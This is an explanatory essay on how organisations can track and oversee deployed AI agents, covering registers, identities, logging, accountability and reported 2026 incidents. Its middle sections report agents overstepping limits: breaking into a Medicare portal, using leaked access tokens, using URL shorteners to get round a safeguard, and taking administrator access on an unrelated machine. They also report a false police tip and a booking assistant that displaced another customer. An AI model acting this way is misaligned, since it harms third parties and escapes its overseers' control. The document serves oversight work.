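# Making AI agents visible to the people accountable for them

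## What is a deployed AI agent, and who is accountable for it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can plan a step towards a goal, act, observe the result and continue. A chatbot built on the same model returns text, but an agent can also look up a record, send an email, pay out money or change a computer program, and it can do many of these things in a row without a person watching each one. An organisation that puts an agent to work is its deployer, whether or not it built the agent. A deployed agent is one in use, even if only the organisation's own staff deal with it.

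Somebody has to be accountable for what such an agent does. That person may be the employee who set it up, a manager, a director or an elected board member who has never seen the agent in use.

### An invented example

The following organisation does not exist. A housing association in an EU country lets flats to its members, who elect its board. A managing director runs it from day to day. It has put three agents to work:

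- The briefing agent reads public documents, such as planning notices and draft laws, and drafts briefings.
- The tenant agent answers tenants' questions, reads their records and can refund up to €200.
- The website agent changes the code of the association's website and can reach the database.

Real organisations run agents much like these. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups on behalf of the Australian government. They found organisations internally using coding, research and scheduling agents whose output somebody can check. The agents serving customers were narrower, and processed documents or answered queries by following a handbook. A tenant agent that can also pay out money goes further than these customer-facing agents.

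### How the loop works

Suppose a tenant writes that the association charged her twice for a replacement key. The model receives her message together with its instructions and produces a request to look up her account. Software around the model turns the request into a database query and returns the result, two charges of €35, to the model as new text. On the next pass, the model produces a refund request, which the software sends to the payment service. Once the service confirms the payment, the model writes a reply to the tenant and the loop ends.

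Nobody at the association laid out those steps beforehand. If the database had returned a single charge, the agent might have asked the tenant for a bank statement instead. Reid and colleagues use this loop of planning, acting, observing and repeating to distinguish agents from other systems. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) instead regard agency as a matter of degree, which rises as a system acts more directly in the world, over longer periods and with less human direction. Reid and colleagues' definition is easier to use for an organisation deciding which systems to list as agents.

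Reid and colleagues use "plan" to describe output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, without implying understanding or intent.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for deployers from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), breaks an agent into its parts. The model interprets inputs and produces the plan. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits, for instance that it must never discuss one tenant with another. Memory holds information from earlier exchanges or reference material. Tools are the outside systems the agent can use, such as a database, an email account, a payment service or a command line. The May 2026 version also counts controls and logging among the core parts.

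A language model produces only text. The software that runs the loop, which engineers often call the harness, converts that text into an action, such as a payment, and converts the outcome back into text. The harness is therefore a natural place to record an action or to hold it until a person approves it. However, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies, warns that tools may operate outside the boundary that an organisation monitors. For example, the harness may record that the website agent ran a script but not what the script then did.

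An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. According to Reid and colleagues, commercial coding agents already do this to work on several parts of a problem at once. The website agent on the association's list may therefore have four sub-agents running at eleven in the morning and none by noon.

All three of the association's agents could run on the same model. Chan and colleagues point out that agents built on the same underlying system can have different tools, and that their instructions can make them behave differently. If the board knows only which model the association has bought, it knows very little about what the agents can do.

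### What an agent can do, and how far it decides alone

An agent's action-space and its autonomy are easy to confuse. Action-space is IMDA's term for the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can also change it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue its goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how much a person takes part.

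In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do almost nothing, yet it may run unsupervised in the background all day, while an agent with many powerful tools may stop regularly to ask its user for guidance. They argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that its autonomy need not rise just because the model has become more capable.

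Scales of this kind are much older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA draws on their work for a four-step scale, from a person approving every action to a person only observing. The table applies this scale to the tenant who paid twice for her key.

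| IMDA's step | Part that the person plays | What happens to the €35 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves the account lookup, the payment and the reply |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | The agent looks up the account; a clerk approves the payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | The agent pays, and would ask only above an amount fixed in advance |
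| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the work later | The agent pays, and a clerk may check the refund next week |

The association could move the tenant agent from the top row to the bottom without changing any of its tools. It could also choose a different row for each kind of action, so that the agent answers questions about rubbish collection on its own but waits for a clerk before making a payment. A single autonomy level for the whole agent would not show these differences.

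An autonomy level also describes an agent's design, which cannot guarantee that the person is paying attention. Feng and colleagues concede that a disengaged approver may rubber-stamp requests, and they note that an agent that needs only one easy approval before a risky act may be about as risky as one that never asks. Their "observer" has a more limited role than IMDA's. This observer can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but has no other way to change what the agent does.

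### Visibility

The people accountable for these agents cannot follow every step the agents take, and a manager with no information about them may first hear of a mistake from a tenant. Chan and colleagues use the word visibility for "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They compare it with the ways people already monitor those who act for them. For example, employers hold performance reviews, shareholders get audits, and citizens can file freedom of information requests. They focus on deployed agents because tests before release do not account for the tools and data connected later.

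Their definition serves regulators and the public as well as deployers. Inside an organisation, it should also require that the information reach accountable people in a form they can act on. A board member with twenty minutes before a meeting can't use a file of ten thousand tool calls.

Chan and colleagues assess three kinds of measure:

- Agent identifiers show whether an AI agent is taking part in an interaction and, if need be, which one, as when a refund request carries a label that links it to the tenant agent.
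- Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, so that somebody can flag a problem and intervene.
- Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can later reconstruct what it did and why.

Real-time monitoring can be done without storing the data. This matters for the tenant agent because a complete log of its work would contain a lot of private information about the tenants.

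### Who may have to answer

Accountability has a fairly exact meaning in the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament or a court. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An AI agent can generate an explanation, but, as Reid and colleagues observe, deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to it. The actor therefore has to be a person or an organisation.

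The nearest candidate for the accountable person is the agent's owner, a named person who answers for that one agent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent should have an owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless somebody renews it. The paper reasons that an agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and continues after the person who gave the instruction has moved on.

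At the housing association, the head of tenant services manages the refund process and answers for refunds, whether a clerk or an agent pays them. The directors above the managers decide what the organisation will use agents for. IMDA makes top decision-makers responsible for setting goals, defining permitted uses, limiting access to data and deciding how problems are escalated.

IMDA puts board members in that same group, which suits a company better than an association or a co-operative. Elected members are on both sides of Bovens's accountability relationship, because they question the managing director and also answer to the tenants who elected them and can vote them out. They may well be retired teachers or bus drivers, and the tenants did not elect them for their ability to read an activity log.

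IMDA's chain also includes the suppliers that develop models, provide platforms, build applications and offer tools. A small deployer may depend on all of them. If the association rents its tenant agent as a hosted service, the supplier may hold the detailed records of what the agent did, while the association deals with the tenant. IMDA advises deployers to set out each party's obligations in contracts and to ask for features such as logs of tool calls. If a supplier cannot provide these features, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

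### How responsibility spreads

Suppose the tenant agent pays a refund to the wrong household. The owner gave the agent the refund tool, the head of tenant services wrote the refund rules, the managing director approved the project, and the board accepted the risk. The supplier may have changed the model the week before. Each of them could, with some reason, blame someone else.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which an agent destroyed its owner's data at someone else's request. Fault might lie with the owner, the person who made the request or the deploying organisation, and the paper concludes that current designs do not make responsibility clear or enforceable. Responsibility is even harder to assign when several agents work together. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a payment error that arises from separate planning, retrieval and execution agents, with parts of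 the explanation in different logs. It recommends that organisations define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

The usual answer is that the deployer is primarily accountable. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) defends this view because organisations choose whether to deploy a system, how much authority to grant it, what evidence to keep and which risks to accept. The model is one component of that deployment. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) adds that a model provider cannot determine who may legitimately grant an exception under the deployer's policy. For example, whether a tenant in arrears should get a €180 refund depends on the association's rules, which model providers don't know.

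I find no serious rival to this answer in principle, but in practice it asks a lot.

Governance staff interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) said that deployers struggle to have humans oversee every agent and every decision. They feared that agents would keep setting themselves tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. Liability may also only punish the deployer after the harm has happened.

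Naming the deployer also leaves open who inside it should do what. IMDA reports how the Singapore arm of the professional services firm PwC divided the work for a system that drafts sections of internal reports, much like the briefing agent. A technology risk team advises on controls. The development team builds the system, monitors it and manages changes to the model. Specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. The "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure human oversight is in place. Although the tasks are spread over four groups, a tenant or regulator with a question about a similar system would know to start with the use case owner.

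### Seeing, intervening and answering

Seeing what an agent does, having the authority to intervene and being accountable for the result are separate, and a person may have any one of them without the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this distinction mainly about the companies that build the most advanced models, where outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They also apply it to organisations that only use AI. By their definition, an organisation has control only if someone in it can notice that things are going badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo the decision, and would face consequences for failing to act.

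Some software already builds in this separation. Microsoft advises that each agent identity in Entra Agent ID, its system for managing agents' identities and access, should have a designated party accountable for the agent's actions. Its documentation divides the work among three roles. A "sponsor" answers for the agent's business purpose and can disable its identity, but cannot change its settings. An "owner" is a technical administrator who can change those settings. A "manager" can see the agents that report to them and request access for those agents, but cannot modify or delete them. Only the sponsor is mandatory. The person whom most guidance would call the agent's owner is closer to Microsoft's sponsor.

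Good records alone do not make anyone accountable. Bovens excludes transparency alone from his definition of accountability because no particular forum necessarily scrutinizes open information. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a record lets a person explain a decision, but that naming an owner is merely decorative unless the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy or a sanction.

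The gaps might show at the housing association on a winter evening when the tenant agent pays forty refunds in an hour. A technician on night duty can disable the agent, but does not know that a boiler has failed or that the association promised compensation. The head of tenant services knows about the boiler, but will not see the refunds until the morning report. The chair of the board, who has to explain the payments at the next members' meeting, could neither see nor stop them.

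## Why does unseen agent work weaken oversight?

If clerks had paid those forty refunds, the chair of the board would probably have heard well before the members' meeting. A clerk would have had to come in that evening and claim overtime. They would have phoned the head of tenant services to check that the compensation was real, and by the next morning half the office would have known about the boiler. Overtime claims, phone calls and office talk like this keep the board informed, though nobody designed them to do so.

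People who oversee an organisation rely on indirect signs of its work more than they usually realise. They rarely watch anyone make a decision, so they infer what is happening from signs such as a request for a new post, a payroll total or a colleague who looks worried. Agent work can grow without producing any of these signs, and overseers may then assume that nothing has changed.

### What human work leaves behind

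Suppose the housing association agrees to book repairs for a neighbouring estate as well as its own. If people do the work, the head of tenant services has to request a new post and the managing director has to find the money. The new officer's salary appears in the payroll, and the IT technician receives an account request listing the systems the officer will need. The officer gets a manager, a probation period and colleagues. Even a board member who never asks about repairs will come across the new work several times a year.

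Now suppose the tenant agent does it. An employee adds a paragraph to the agent's instructions and connects it to the contractor's calendar, and the bookings start that afternoon. Nobody hires anyone, and there may be no access request either, because the agent may use delegated access, meaning the access of the employee who set it up. The supplier's bill may rise, but a total for model use does not show what the extra use was for. If the employee had instead connected a new agent of their own and told nobody, the association would have an unregistered agent, and managers would not know to ask about it.

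Rules can restore much of the paperwork. The association could require a register entry whenever an agent takes on a new task, much as it requires a form when a person takes up a post, but colleagues are harder to replace. In *Closing the Democratic Loop* (2026), a Cooperative AI Foundation talk, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, argues that some accountability exists today because important decisions pass through people, who can object, leak, testify, receive a subpoena or leave records in their emails. As agents take over the work, the evidence moves into model calls and agent logs. Bakker is mainly concerned with the companies that build the most advanced models, since they are likely to automate much of their own work first, but he applies the argument to governments and other companies too.

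A clerk who thinks a refund is wrong can refuse to pay it, ask a colleague about it or mention it to a board member, even if nobody foresaw the problem. An activity log may contain the same facts, but nobody sees them there until somebody reads it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the whole factory without fear of punishment. Once agents do the work, somebody has to decide in advance what will trigger a stop.

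Outsiders have recently learned a good deal from people inside AI companies. Nolan (2026) describes in *Fortune* how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, based partly on accounts from unnamed employees who had known about it for weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters also reported that the company's leadership had known about the incident and had hidden it while dealing with another one. The wiki incident had looked to OpenAI like a research finding because, unlike the other incident, it had no security consequences for a third party.

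Human witnesses were slow here, and the public depended on a few of them being willing to talk. But an incident that no employee had noticed could not have come out this way. OpenAI's new procedure for disclosing such incidents also depends on people noticing them. Any employee may flag a case for review, Gulf News reported in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company then aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

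### Employers, shareholders and citizens

When one party delegates work to another, it usually knows less about the work than the party doing it. Chan and colleagues compare the oversight of agents to employers' performance reviews, shareholders' audits and citizens' freedom of information requests, all of which narrow that gap. The information matters because each group can act on it. Directors owe shareholders legal duties, and shareholders can in some cases dismiss the management. Citizens can take what they learn into account when they vote. The prospect of such action gives the people being watched a reason to behave well.

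These arrangements mostly assume that the person who answers for the work knows what happened. A managing director who hides something from the board knows what it is, and a persistent auditor may get them to disclose it. With agents, the managing director may know no more than the board. If a tenant asks at the members' meeting whether the association has taken on repairs for the neighbouring estate, the chair may turn to the managing director, and both may say no in good faith even though an agent has agreed to the work.

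Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away one delegation at a time. A paragraph added to an agent's instructions would seem too minor for a board agenda. After a year there might be thirty such paragraphs, without any meeting having decided how much of the association's work the agent should do.

### Harm that builds up slowly

A large, sudden mistake tends to get noticed because tenants complain or the bank calls. Chan and colleagues are more worried about delayed harms, which appear long after the action, and diffuse harms, which come in pieces too small for anyone to recognise individually. Their example is an agent with the continuing goal of hiring the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens applications, interviews candidates, makes the final choice and then analyses how well its hires perform. If the agent is biased, the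 bias may become entrenched before anyone identifies it, and the worst effects may be visible only to someone who compares many companies that use such agents.

The tenant agent could cause a small version of this harm. It might ask for a bank statement more often when a tenant writes in poor Dutch or German, and some of those tenants might give up. Each would lose €35 without knowing how the agent treated the others. In a team of five clerks, one clerk's refusals might stand out against those of the other four. When a single agent handles every request, there is no such comparison, so the pattern would show only if somebody thought to count refusals by group over several months.

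Speed is another problem because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an agent with no person in the loop may take several consequential actions before anyone notices. An agent can also do work its user doesn't understand, so the user may be unable to recognise a malfunction even while looking at it. For example, a head of tenant services who has never written code could set the website agent to work but would have little chance of spotting a bad change to the database.

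### The Medicare statistics portal

Disclosures from 2026 show how long these delays can last. AI developers were running their own agents in tests or using them internally. Although these companies had security teams and stored records of their agents' work, they took weeks or months to find out what had happened. An organisation with one IT technician should not expect to find out sooner without deliberate effort.

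The best-documented case is the breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In Australian time, the main events were these:

- 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m.: an internal OpenAI agent, working on a question about medical spending, fails to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It turns to the Medicare portal, breaks in and retrieves both public and non-public data.
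- 12 August at the latest: OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs.
- 10 September, 2.42 a.m.: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12 p.m.: the agency's security staff find the email during a daily sweep of the inbox.
- 15 September: they confirm that the weakness in the portal is real.
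- 19 September: nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

The prime minister made the breach public on 24 September. OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, and describes the portal as a legacy system.

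OpenAI could have seen this sooner. The agent had already failed to get restricted data from one public body when it moved on to another, and a monitor set to look for that pattern could have flagged it before the break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues also recount that in May, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from agents in other internal tests but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An inquiry in May might have led to closer monitoring before the agent reached the portal in June.

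The Australian server carried out the agent's instructions and stored its test file, and nobody on the Australian side noticed. The government's taskforce is to examine why nobody noticed, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

More visibility would have done little to prevent the delays that followed, because the people who knew about the breach could have told everyone who needed to act. OpenAI knew for about four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. During those weeks its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister without reporting the breach, according to Mynavi News. The email then went unread for a day and a half and took another week to reach the people who answer to parliament. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.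 Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned to inform people even when its information is partial. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and will monitor new models more closely during training.

Reporting deadlines usually address only part of such a delay. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but The Next Web notes that the five days start when the provider becomes aware of the breach. A rule like that could have shortened the four weeks of silence, but not the nearly eight weeks in which nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

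### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect, and that the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The company judged from the transcript that the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

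Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Going by the dates, the delay was more than eleven weeks.

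| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer found out | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Affected agency told | 10 September | 7 October |
| Public told | 24 September | 9 October |
| Time before the developer knew | About 54 days | 72 days |
| Time from knowing to telling the agency | About 29 days | 9 days |

Anthropic was much quicker than OpenAI to tell the agency concerned, but slower to find out. Anthropic had a transcript of the model's work from the start, and the police had the message. Someone at Anthropic looking at a list of every form the model had submitted could have seen within seconds that one had gone to a murder inquiry. The police could not have known that an AI model had written the message unless it had carried an agent identifier, the kind of label that Chan and colleagues propose.

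A monitor that looked only for broken rules might have missed the false homicide tip. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but not ordinary form submissions. Whoever wrote them presumably did not anticipate a police tip line. A narrower instruction could have prevented the tip, as could a rule requiring a person to approve each submission to a real website before it was sent. After the discovery, Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step for future tests, according to the police statement in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

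### Anthropic's other website incidents

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic published on 9 October. The company had started examining its models' transcripts in July, beginning with cybersecurity tests in which the models were supposed to have no internet access. It later widened the search to tests on live websites and its own staff's use of Claude, as ITmedia reported in *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). Anthropic describes most of what it found as persistence, meaning that when the model could not complete its task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

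Some of the cases were mistakes. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. Several times it submitted the form anyway because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real site and submitted the real form. Software that held each submission for approval would have caught these cases, and a record of which form was submitted, on which site, and when would be enough to detect them.

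In other cases, the way the agent got the data would have been hard to recognise as a problem. Claude Mythos 5 was working with a local government's property map, whose website sends working access tokens to every visitor's browser. The model took the tokens from a settings file and used them to query the map's server directly, which gave it public data that the authority provides only for a fee. Because the tokens were valid, these requests could look much like any others to the server. While one of Anthropic's own researchers was using Mythos 5, the model did something similar with a token from a state agency's public dashboard. A user who reads only the finished answer has no particular reason to ask how the agent obtained the data.

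Several models also used free URL shorteners to get around a length limit on some of their web tools. Anthropic had set the limit to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, in which hostile text or code makes a system do something it should not. A log would show an ordinary-looking short URL, and a reviewer would have to know about the limit and follow the link to see why it mattered.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked. It also informed every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

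Telling an agency what an AI agent did does not guarantee that the public will hear about it. In Georgia, Claude requested an access token without being prompted and used it to collect aggregate vote counts for a statistics project. It did not access the voter register or any individual voter's record. Anthropic told the secretary of state's office, but the public did not learn of the incident for about three weeks. According to The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State's Voter Data*, a source told the news site Axios that federal officials had urged the office to disclose it, without success. More monitoring at Anthropic could not have ended this delay, because the state office already knew what had happened.

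### Agents keep fuller records than people do

Ten weeks after Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its tip, Anthropic could quote the message word for word and describe the instructions that led to it. Few employers could do the same for a temporary worker's phone call after that long. An agent's inputs and tool calls pass through software that can store all of them, whereas clerks forget and some lie. It is therefore reasonable to object that agent work is more visible than human work, and that keeping the logs would make up for the lost human traces.

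The objection is largely right about finding out what happened once somebody suspects a problem. The Medicare and Philadelphia timelines exist because the companies had kept records, but those records had existed for weeks before anyone looked in the right place. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review it began because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By its own account, Anthropic began its transcript review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The earliest incidents it had found at that point dated from April.

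Anthropic later found an older case. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a hacking exercise and accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried eight times to end the task and failed. It then looked for another way to finish, found a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation, used a stored password to gain administrator access, and viewed one person's private information. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the exercise was supposed to be sealed off from the internet but was left connected by a set-up mistake. Anthropic made the case public in September, about eight months later. A new employee who had failed eight times to end a broken exercise would have gone to find somebody, but the agent's attempts went into a transcript instead.

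Oversight is difficult partly because there are so many records. Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts by the time it found its four cases of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would need about 900 years to read them all. The tenant agent will never produce that many transcripts, but the head of tenant services can't read even a few hundred conversations a day.

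Software therefore has to do most of the reading. Bakker proposes automated systems that check agents' traces against their organisation's specific commitments and report serious violations to people inside or outside it. For the housing association, one such commitment might be that no tenant receives more than €200 in refunds without a clerk's agreement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check that runs while the agent works. If a model tries to break out of a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This comes close to having a colleague who notices problems and speaks up, but the check covers only problems its designers anticipated.

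Monitoring also makes errors. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a similar service, warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. It tells developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

Keeping full logs also doesn't settle who may read them. The Philadelphia police could search their own records, but they depended on Anthropic to tell them there was something to search for. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate its four hacking cases, which is more than most organisations offer. Employees, by contrast, can approach a regulator or a journalist without their employer's agreement. Keeping everything also has a drawback, because a fuller log may reveal more about the tenants who wrote to the agent.

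### Companies have run unattended software for decades

Organizations and households have long used unattended software without losing oversight. The association's rent system has charged every household on the first of the month for years without worrying the board. Banks settle payments overnight, and thermostats run heating systems without a person watching.

The rent system, however, follows steps a programmer wrote. If it makes a mistake, it will probably repeat it for every household in the same position, so a treasurer who checks a few statements learns something about all the others. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. During one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview used a university's public analysis tool and got an error message. A conventional program would have reported the error and stopped. The model found another script on the university's server, used that script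 to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in the code and exploited it to run its calculation on the server. Nobody who approved the use of an analysis tool would have thought they were approving this.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a more everyday example in August. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. An ordinary booking app would have shown that the class was full.

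The history of unattended software also weakens the objection. Chan and colleagues mention the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs entered a destabilising feedback loop. They also note that oversight bodies already monitor trading algorithms and enforce rules on them. Once software began to take decisions that could hurt other people, society began to supervise it more closely than it would a thermostat.

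The objection is strongest for agents with a narrow task, few tools and no power to change anything important. An agent that can only sort incoming post into five folders needs hardly more oversight than a mail filter. Of the association's three agents, the briefing agent seems closest to this, since it only reads public documents and drafts summaries. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal also had a research task, a question about medical spending, and researchers go to that portal for statistics. That agent ran without the usual safeguards of a released model, so the briefing agent is much less likely to do anything similar. Still, "reads public documents" describes what the board wants from the agent, and somebody has to check what it actually does when a website refuses it a document.

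## How can an organisation know which agents are running and what they are doing?

Suppose the managing director opens a screen that lists the briefing agent, the tenant agent and the website agent, with the word "running" beside each. Several things have to happen before that word can appear:

1. Somebody, or some software, discovers that the agent exists.
2. The agent gets an identity, so that other systems can tell its actions from everyone else's.
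3. Somebody enters it in the agent register, with an owner and a purpose.
4. Software collects events from its work, such as tool calls and errors.
5. A rule turns those events into a status.

Mistakes early in this chain are the hardest to notice. If the rule in the last step is wrong, the screen shows a wrong status, and somebody who works with the agent may object. But if nobody has discovered an agent, it is missing from the screen, and the list still looks complete.

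### Finding the agents

An organisation can start with its identity system, which issues accounts and checks what each account may use, but this system lists only the agents that have their own identity. In Microsoft's Entra, administrators see the agents that have an Entra Agent ID, and Microsoft directs anyone who wants the full inventory to a separate product, Agent 365. Agents with delegated access are easy to miss because their activity can appear under an employee's name. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, agents in large companies usually run with access delegated by whoever created them.

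Software on the organisation's computers can search for agents that employees have installed. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, the May 2026 launch announcement for Agent 365, describes a search of Windows devices that at first looked only for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Microsoft planned to add others, such as Claude Code. This kind of search finds only the programs it is set up to recognise, and it doesn't cover a board member's private laptop.

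Network traffic can reveal an unlisted agent, because most agents have to contact a model over the internet. However, an employee chatting with the same model may produce similar traffic. Network monitoring can also miss agents. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) explains that, for agents on employees' computers, Microsoft's network controls work only where the organisation has installed Microsoft's network software. An agent on a supplier's servers may send nothing through the organisation's network.

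Developers build and host many agents in cloud accounts. Agent 365 can connect to an organisation's Amazon and Google cloud accounts and list the agents it finds there, though this feature was still in preview at launch. An administrator has to connect each account first, so Agent 365 will miss agents in accounts the administrator doesn't know about, such as one an employee opened with their own credit card.

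Agents can also arrive in software the organisation already uses. Reid and colleagues note that suppliers are building agents into everyday office products, which makes them available to non-technical staff by default. Nobody installs anything or opens an account, and the only notice may be a paragraph in the supplier's release notes.

A small association can cover some of these gaps cheaply by reading expense claims and asking its suppliers and staff about agents. Staff will be more open about a useful agent if they expect to keep it.

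### Giving each agent an identity

These searches may find the same agent under different names, such as "tenant-bot" in a cloud account and "refunds" in the payment service. To connect the two, the association needs one lasting identifier for the agent, which appears in the records of every system the agent uses.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, linked to a named owner. They advise against letting agents share an account or use the credentials of the person they serve. Suppose the association's three agents shared an account called "automation", and one night that account copied 400 phone numbers from the database. The tenant agent reads tenants' records and the website agent can reach the database, so nobody could tell from the database's log alone which of them had copied the numbers.

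The tenant agent serves hundreds of people, so giving it a separate account does not show whom it was acting for in a particular task. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can lose the link to a responsible person if it does not record this for each task. Each record therefore needs both the agent's identifier and the identity of the person it was acting for.

That also helps with delegated access, which organisations are unlikely to give up. An agent that sorts an employee's inbox needs access to it. If the mail system records "the inbox agent, for this employee", an investigator can at least tell the agent's deletions from the employee's. Reid and colleagues say mature standards already exist for closing such gaps, so the remaining work is mostly administrative.

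### What belongs in the register

*Agentic Explainability at Scale*, by two researchers at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, draws on interviews with ten governance practitioners and a survey of 370 executives. Almost all the practitioners agreed that an inventory has to come before any other explanation of what agents do. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one of them said. They wanted the inventory to show which agents exist, who owns them, where they are deployed and whether they are active.

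Ten interviews conducted by a vendor are weak evidence of what organisations in general want. But the practitioners' reasoning doesn't depend on how many people were interviewed, since nobody can set a budget or an expiry date for an agent they don't know exists. In the survey, 76.1% of the executives rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. That figure deserves less weight, because few executives would tell a researcher that audit trails are unimportant.

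The practitioners also asked for an "agent card" for each agent, comparable to the nutrition label on food. It would list things like the agent's inputs and outputs, its expected behaviour, its level of autonomy and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. With three agents, the association can put most of this in the register itself. Its entry for the tenant agent might look like this:

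| Field | Entry | Who or what keeps it current |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | tenant-agent-01 | Identity system |
| Owner | Ilse Brandt, head of tenant services | Managing director |
| Purpose | Answer tenants' questions and refund mistaken charges of up to €200 | Owner |
| Model and version | The supplier's standard model, version of 14 September 2026 | Activity log |
| Instructions | Version 23, last changed 2 December 2026 | Harness |
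| Tools | Tenant records (read), payment service (refund), email (send) | Harness |
| Data | Names, addresses, rent accounts, tenants' messages | Owner |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 | Owner |
| Last activity | 4 December 2026, 16.42: replied to a tenant | Activity log |

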